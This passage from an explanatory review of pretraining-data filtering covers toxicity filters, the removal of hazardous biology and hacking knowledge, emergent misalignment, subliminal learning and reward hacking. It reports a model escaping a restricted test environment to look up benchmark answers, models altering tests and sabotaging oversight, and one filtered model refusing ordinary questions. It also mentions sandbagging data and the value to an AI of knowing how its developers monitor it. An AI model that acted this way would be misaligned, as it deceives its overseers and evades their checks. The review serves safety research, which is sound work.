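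Pornography explains part of the difference. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but they worry that because women are already under-represented in web text, a model trained on the filtered version learns even less about them. The study counts only people with an entry in a public database, so it can't show what happens to pages that discuss a group without naming anyone.

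The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A classifier from one open corpus flagged 2,649 sentences, and a profanity checker from another flagged only 36 per cent of those. Two developers who both say they remove toxic text may therefore remove mostly different text.

Quality filters were the worst at removing harmful text. One such filter, which favours text resembling pages from popular Reddit links, removed 45 per cent of the sentences in the study but only 31 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The flagged share of the remaining text therefore rose by about a quarter. The same effect made FineWeb look nearly as toxic as raw Common Crawl.

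Toxicity filters also remove good writing. Parmar and colleagues sorted the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by subject, quality and toxicity. Pages on sensitive subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality text, after technical subjects such as science and health, but the toxicity classifier often rated them as toxic. Most were news articles about events such as wars and protests. A developer who removes these pages loses clear writing about harm, the material most likely to teach a model what harm is and why people object to it.

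Selecting text for both low toxicity and high quality may avoid some of this loss. Parmar and colleagues chose training text that resembled pages with both qualities, and a model with 2 billion parameters then averaged 55.6 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 54.9 per cent without the selection. Tice and colleagues' word filter also had little effect on general ability, lowering the average on seven tests from 49 to 48 per cent. Adding good examples throughout training lowered it to 45 per cent, but improved behaviour much more than filtering did.

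### What developers do in practice

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight ways to filter out harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and human review. The reports on ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mentioned none. Others were vague. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, says Google used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content, but doesn't give enough detail for anyone to reproduce the filtering.

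The survey also found that developers have become less open about filtering. The makers of C4 released filtered and unfiltered versions, which let others study what the filter had removed. Most later developers have published neither their filters nor the results, though there are exceptions, such as the teams behind the open corpora Dolma and RefinedWeb. Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers have lost interest in filtering and now rely mainly on post-training to reduce harm.

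Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of curated text and later trained for safety with reinforcement learning. It refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These rates were measured after safety training, so finding out how much the choice of pretraining data contributed to them would require a second model trained on differently filtered text. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their training runs at about $35,000. A comparison at Beam's scale would cost far more, which helps explain why the controlled evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

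## Whether filtering removes the ability to carry out a plan

Researchers designed the filters in those experiments to change how a model behaves. Other researchers filter training data to keep a model from learning how to do particular kinds of harm. This second use of filtering needs separate evidence because it concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

The damage depends on how often an agent attempts harm and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts fraud in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and 30 per cent of its attempts succeed. It then commits 3 successful frauds per 100,000 tasks, and halving either rate would halve that number. Post-training mostly lowers the number of attempts, while removing knowledge lowers the share that succeed.

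A model's lack of knowledge matters most when other safeguards have failed. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing, and it will then attempt whatever they ask. Much of the research on removing knowledge therefore concerns open-weight models.

### Anthropic's paired models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to score every document in a corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

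Anthropic tested the models on WMDP, a public set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent without filtering to 30.8 per cent with it. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so filtering cut the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. Anthropic reports this as a "33% relative" reduction.

Neither model knew much about the subject. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so the unfiltered model knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the filtered one about 8 per cent. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, and if that is a standard error, the true reduction could be between about 22 and 44 per cent. The researchers compared several thresholds and reported the full figures for one that worked well, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

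At that threshold, the filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics. The mathematics scores were noisier than the rest, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

Choosing a classifier was difficult. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, from a list of suspicious names to a large language model with written instructions. They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless and hazardous science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, given written instructions, did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

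The small model made the first pass because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the machine-written ones. A high score on a tidy test set is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform, as it was to how many toxic pages a corpus contains.

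### Models that never learned the subject

A larger experiment tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons.

The filter searched for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strong version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the matches in the final stage and removed only those it labelled relevant, which made up 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents. This suggests that roughly half of the keyword matches were harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent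 of the computation needed for training.

The researchers first had to fix the WMDP biology questions, because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on them. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' other abilities did not noticeably decline.

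The flaw in the test also affects how to interpret Anthropic's result. If clues such as length helped both of Anthropic's models, part of the filtered model's remaining 5.8 points came from those clues, and the filter removed more than a third of what the unfiltered model knew.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

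The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining. Anyone able to do that could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

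Filtering's protection fails if someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and use facts they had not learned. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using supplied text, so it complements filtering. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

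An agent with a search engine could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together, because a novice lacks that kind of help.

The researchers also tried adding text, which had worked best in the experiments on conduct. They used a language model to rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and mixed these into the final stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, but were too inconsistent with one another to teach a false belief.

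### Removing words instead of documents

When one paragraph of a long page is harmful, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the page or keep the paragraph. A model can learn from even small fragments that are kept. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, a few of which quoted some French, and the model picked up basic French from the quotations.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use a classifier that judges each token in its context, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tested two ways of handling the tokens it flags. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank marker, so they never reach the model.

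The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real ones. They tried to remove medicine while keeping related subjects such as biology. In a model with 521 million parameters, token filtering could worsen predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to predictions of biology text.

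Both filtering methods had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because the unfiltered models covered a range of only two or three powers of ten in computation, and the estimate relies on extending their trend line well below the smallest of them.

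Other tests also showed a large loss of ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. The models with token filtering did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in biology and no worse in other subjects. Their free-form answers to common health questions were often irrelevant, repetitive or confidently false.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. Token removal took 13 times as long to undo as RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as long as RMU, far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for it. The two studies used different safeguards, subjects and measures, so neither figure for document filtering is likely to hold in general.

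Removing knowledge did not always make the models harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token removal result seems to conflict with the finding that models trained without 4chan posts were harder to make less abusive. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can easily distinguish a subject it was trained on from one it was not. Abuse is harder to separate because it uses words that also occur in harmless text. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble distinguishing one unfamiliar branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train such a model to refuse one removed subject and attempt another.

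When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text compensated for a weak classifier, but also removed more harmless text and made the models worse at everything else.

The effect of model size could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. Tests on models with at most 7 billion parameters can't show whether this would happen in the largest current models, which have hundreds of times as many.

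### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

One of those large models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a recent test. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it in October 2026 as the successor to Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, for The Next Web, that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. The company also tested a version trained without these cuts. The table shows the results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

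| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker whose tool fails on one target in five can usually try another.

The timing of the filtering may explain part of the weak effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited what K3 had learned in pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from a later stage of general training and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept ordinary programming tasks. In the biology and medicine experiments, by contrast, the filtered models were not trained on the removed text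 at any stage.

The subject itself is probably the other part of the explanation. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing a program. The released model improved on K3 by 47.7 points even though Moonshot had removed the security material it could identify, which suggests that general programming practice produced most of the gain. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, so the model did not have to remember much. Like the biology questions with an abstract attached, the test measured what a model could do with information it was given.

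Moonshot's cuts also don't change what the model is inclined to do. Constantin mentions that in August, K3 broke out of a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with less hacking skill might fail at this more often, but it would have the same reason to try.

### Specialised knowledge and everyday scheming

Filtering removed specialised biology knowledge well but hacking skill poorly. Filters for generally unsafe text did worse, and one made a model comply with more harmful requests. To investigate this difference, O'Brien and colleagues applied hostile fine-tuning to the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on the safest text. These models did not consistently resist it better than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise facts that a model learns from a small part of its corpus, but not tendencies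 that require no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests.

They present this as speculation, and the comparison is loose because the two groups of models differed in size, training data and tests. But there are good reasons to expect the same division between specialised knowledge and everyday scheming, such as lying to a customer or threatening a colleague.

Filtering leaves fewer documents on rare subjects than on common ones. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 10,000 explain a specialised technique and 100 million show someone deceiving another person. A filter that catches 99 per cent of each leaves 100 documents on the technique and a million on deceit. A model might fail to learn the technique from 100 documents, but a million examples are enough for it to learn deceit. To leave only 100 documents on deceit, the filter could miss no more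 than one in a million. The GPT-4 Omni labeller in the audit of toxic pages missed about one in five on its test set.

Everyday deceit is also hard to separate from the surrounding text. Specialised subjects have their own vocabulary, which is why a list of terms worked so well for biology. A lie such as "the cheque is in the post" contains no suspicious word, and whether it is false depends on facts that may appear pages earlier or nowhere in the text. A thorough filter would have to delete most novels, much history and court reporting, and advice on recognising fraud.

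Even a perfect filter might fail, because a model could work out for itself how to lie. Lying mainly requires understanding that people act on their beliefs and that statements change beliefs, which a model can learn from accounts of surprise parties, poker games and honest misunderstandings. To make a threat, it only needs to know what somebody values and how that person might lose it. By contrast, a model cannot deduce most details of a difficult laboratory procedure from general knowledge, because researchers discovered them by experiment.

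Feedback during training widens the gap. When an agent lies to a simulated customer, the customer's replies show within a few messages whether the lie worked, so reinforcement learning can reward and refine the skill. A language model can't run a biology experiment in the same way. Hacking falls between these cases because some of it depends on specialised knowledge, but the result of an attempt is clear immediately. The modest effect of Moonshot's cuts is consistent with this.

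Some scheming depends on specialised knowledge. A large bank fraud may require details of how the bank checks transfers, and an AI system trying to deceive its developers would benefit from knowing how they monitor it. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, in the hope of making models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about the traps and monitoring methods that developers use. Neither team tested its proposal. Tice and colleagues' filter for talk of AI probably removed many such papers, but their test measured which action a model chose, not how well it could avoid detection. Even if such filtering worked, an agent with web access could still read the papers while planning, so a developer would have to restrict what the agent can look up as well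 as what it learns in training.

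## Harmful behaviour that does not come from harmful text

A model could still behave harmfully even if a filter removed every harmful plan from its pretraining corpus. The theorem about birthdays shows that a model can make false statements after training on error-free text. Later training can also make a model malicious, even when none of the examples in that training express malice.

### Narrow training with broad effects

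In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers, including arguments for enslaving humans, to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The flawed code is not harmful planning content under the definition used here, because it contains no stated aim to harm anyone.

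*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and maths. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the loss of earlier safety training does not fully explain the effect.

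*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured the rates in four open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or security that were either sound or subtly harmful. The dataset excludes overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and collected 30 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged coherent but misaligned.

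| Model | After harmful medical advice | After harmful legal advice | After harmful security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

After training on sound advice, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. The questions invite extreme answers, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower. They would also depend on what users ask for. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spreads more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine will also tutor badly in finance, but it is less likely to write misleading summaries.

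Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse once developers notice it. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in the insecure-code model with 200 harmless examples. Emergent misalignment is therefore poor evidence that a minimum rate of dangerous behaviour survives all post-training, but it does show that a clean pretraining corpus would not be enough to prevent such behaviour.

A filter that judges one example at a time may miss the cause of harmful behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful example contributed to misalignment, then retrained models without selected examples. The misalignment became much weaker or much stronger depending on which examples they removed. A simple harmfulness score also identified influential examples, so ordinary content filters can help when the individual examples are harmful.

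They help less when each example is harmless by itself. Betley and colleagues later found that a collection of such examples can have a similar effect. For example, a model might learn to give a certain birthplace, favourite composer and breed of dog as its own. Each answer is harmless, but together they may fit a particular dictator, and the model may start to answer political questions as he would.

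### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers.
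3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Hughes (2026) reported in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models acquired violent tendencies from another model's data, although the data never mentioned violence.

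Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment passes from teacher to student. They used bad advice on medicine or sport to make Llama 3.1 8B misaligned, then used this teacher to train a fresh copy, the student, on either general requests or maths problems. They removed the teacher's misaligned answers to the general requests before training the student. The table shows how often the student later gave misaligned answers about medicine and sport.

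| Training method | General requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The student imitates the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The student writes answers and the teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model's rate was 6.7 per cent and the teachers averaged 83.3 per cent. The filter for general requests may have missed some subtly bad advice, so the maths results are better evidence that harmless text can transmit misalignment. In a further test, the student matched the teacher's probabilities on correct reference answers to the maths problems. The teacher had not written these answers, but the student's rate was still 21.8 per cent. Inspecting the text would not have revealed the problem, because the misalignment came from the teacher's probabilities.

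Teacher and student normally have to start from the same model. One proposed explanation, which Nief and colleagues cite, is that a model's tokens are entangled, so training it to favour certain numbers also makes it favour certain unrelated words. Unrelated models mostly don't share these links. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on approval of Stalin, Ronald Reagan and New York City between model families. That experiment used normal-looking prose instead of numbers, and prose may carry faint hints of an opinion that any model can learn.

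The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same standing instruction in training and testing, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Without the instruction during testing, the rate never exceeded 13.1 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their rates may not apply to full training. The dispute continues. According to the title of a July 2026 reply cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), subliminal learning occurs at every size of add-on, given enough data and a suitable learning rate.

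In November 2026, Long and Paulo produced a similar effect without a teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They started with lists of uniformly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a model towards naming a chosen animal. They then changed the model's stated favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training signal. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so a developer could not compile a general list of dangerous numbers to filter out.

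This matters for clean corpora because developers often use one model to train another. Talkie is a language model whose makers tried to exclude all text written after 1931. The blogger Simon Willison quotes them as saying that reinforcement learning with feedback from a modern AI still shaped its behaviour, and that a smaller version came out of this training "speaking in listicles". That habit was visible and harmless, but a supervising model could pass on a worse one.

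### Rewards for bad behaviour

Reward training can produce misalignment without giving the model any harmful text to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers in one area: code, health, law or car maintenance. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Training in many of these areas made it broadly misaligned. In some of its written reasoning, it mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

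Few developers would reward wrong medical advice on purpose, but they may accidentally reward a model for exploiting a fault in the grading, for example by altering a test that its program should pass. Wang and colleagues studied such shortcuts on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice. Filtering out the episodes of cheating may not solve the problem. Askin and colleagues cite a study of realistic training in which doing so did not remove the misalignment that followed.

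The formula for reward training shows why a clean corpus offers limited protection. Suppose a base model takes a dishonest shortcut once in 10,000 attempts. If the shortcut's reward divided by β is 9.4 higher than that of honest work, ideal training raises its rate to about 55 per cent. If filtering had first reduced the starting rate to one in a million, an advantage of 14 would produce the same result.

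Filtering could help more than the formula implies, because training can only reward a shortcut that the model tries. Over 100,000 attempts, a model that tries a shortcut at a rate of one in 10,000 would try it about ten times. At a rate of one in a million, it would have a 90 per cent chance of never trying it. But many shortcuts require no knowledge of crime. A model can learn from an ordinary programming manual that changing a test will make it pass.

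### Forecasting misalignment from the data

If harmless-looking data can have these effects, developers need to predict what a dataset will do to a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such predictions, built from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure.

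In their method, a language model reads a sample of the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. Another step rates how strongly and how broadly these patterns encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines the ratings with how often the failure usually appears after training and how prone the target model already is to it.

The method assigned a higher risk to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored 48 to 65 per cent. A version without access to the data still scored 74 per cent, so much of the method's success comes from information about which failures are common.

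The researchers also used the forecasts to filter data. They mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 of flattering business advice and 250 of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work on coding tasks. An ordinary classifier caught only 2 per cent of the sandbagging examples. Changing the wording of its instructions raised this to 9 per cent, and adding the forecast raised it to 21 per cent, so the classifier still missed most of them.

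On 1,000 real chat examples, the forecast-based filter led to less misalignment than the classifier in three of four models and tied with it in the fourth, Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers measured misalignment by how often the models picked the bad option in multiple-choice questions. However, the forecast-based filter had removed 244 examples and the classifier only 109, so the researchers also tried deleting 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points each version of the data added to the rate of bad choices.

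| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than using the forecast to choose them. In 1,500 simulated conversations with the model, the forecast-based filter did no better than the classifier or no filtering, within the margin of error. Most of these differences are tiny because the chat data contained little to remove.

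None of the 32 datasets tests subliminal learning. A forecaster that reads lists of numbers would presumably find nothing suspicious in them.

### Whether these effects depend on villains

A defender of filtering could reply that the later training only elicits a villainous character the model learned in pretraining. The dictator example supports this, since a model that had never read about him could not recognise him from his tastes. On this view, a model pretrained on a corpus without villains might give bad medical advice but have no villainous character to adopt.

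Studies of the models' internal activity lend some support to the reply. In a study cited by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues linked GPT-4o's misalignment to a pattern of activity associated with bad characters. Vetter and colleagues found similar patterns in open-weight models. Strengthening one such pattern in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, without any harmful fine-tuning. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated such patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

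They then fine-tuned models on those pages, which did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Training on the same content did cause it after a language model had rewritten the pages as questions and answers. Perhaps the pages teach a model only what villains are like, while the question-and-answer format teaches it that the assistant is a villain. The wording of machine-written text may also contribute.

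Other researchers doubt that villains explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model gives more evil answers to questions that its base model represents as closer to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between this distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. The paper concludes that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a pretrained model's internal activity partly predicts which questions will later produce misaligned answers. Pretraining therefore seems to influence how misalignment spreads, but not necessarily through stories about villains.

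*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models that became misaligned after training on insecure code with models playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. None of the characters matched the misaligned models' pattern of answers to a questionnaire on moral values. This is evidence that the misaligned models were not playing any of those eight characters, but a corpus contains many other kinds of villain they could have been playing.

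The most direct test is to give the same harmful fine-tuning to models with different pretraining data. Askin and colleagues did this with a small model and an artificial language in which every task had two valid answers, one of them arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". They raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent, then fine-tuned the model to give misaligned answers in one subject. On the hardest task, the spread to other subjects roughly doubled, from 7 to 15 per cent. On the easiest, it stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. Pretraining can affect how far misalignment spreads, but even the lowest share tested was far above any plausible share of harmful plans in a web corpus.

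Tice and colleagues ran the test on real language models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Every model became misaligned, including the one pretrained without talk of AI and the one pretrained on extra examples of well-behaved AI. No version of the pretraining data consistently gave better results than the others, even though the models had differed greatly before this fine-tuning.

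This result is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment depends on stories about evil computers. It does not show whether text about human villains contributes, because the filter left that text in the corpus. The published answers sound more like human wrongdoers than rogue machines. They include a call for absolute censorship, a claim that men should make most decisions, and a suggestion to steal cars, each from a different model.

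No published experiment appears to have repeated the test after removing human villains from the corpus. The models that Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest text would be a good starting point. Researchers could fine-tune them and their unfiltered counterparts on the same bad medical advice, check that both learned to give it equally often, and then ask both about money, politics and power. If villains in the corpus are necessary for bad behaviour to spread beyond medicine, the filtered models should give bad medical advice but answer the other questions decently.
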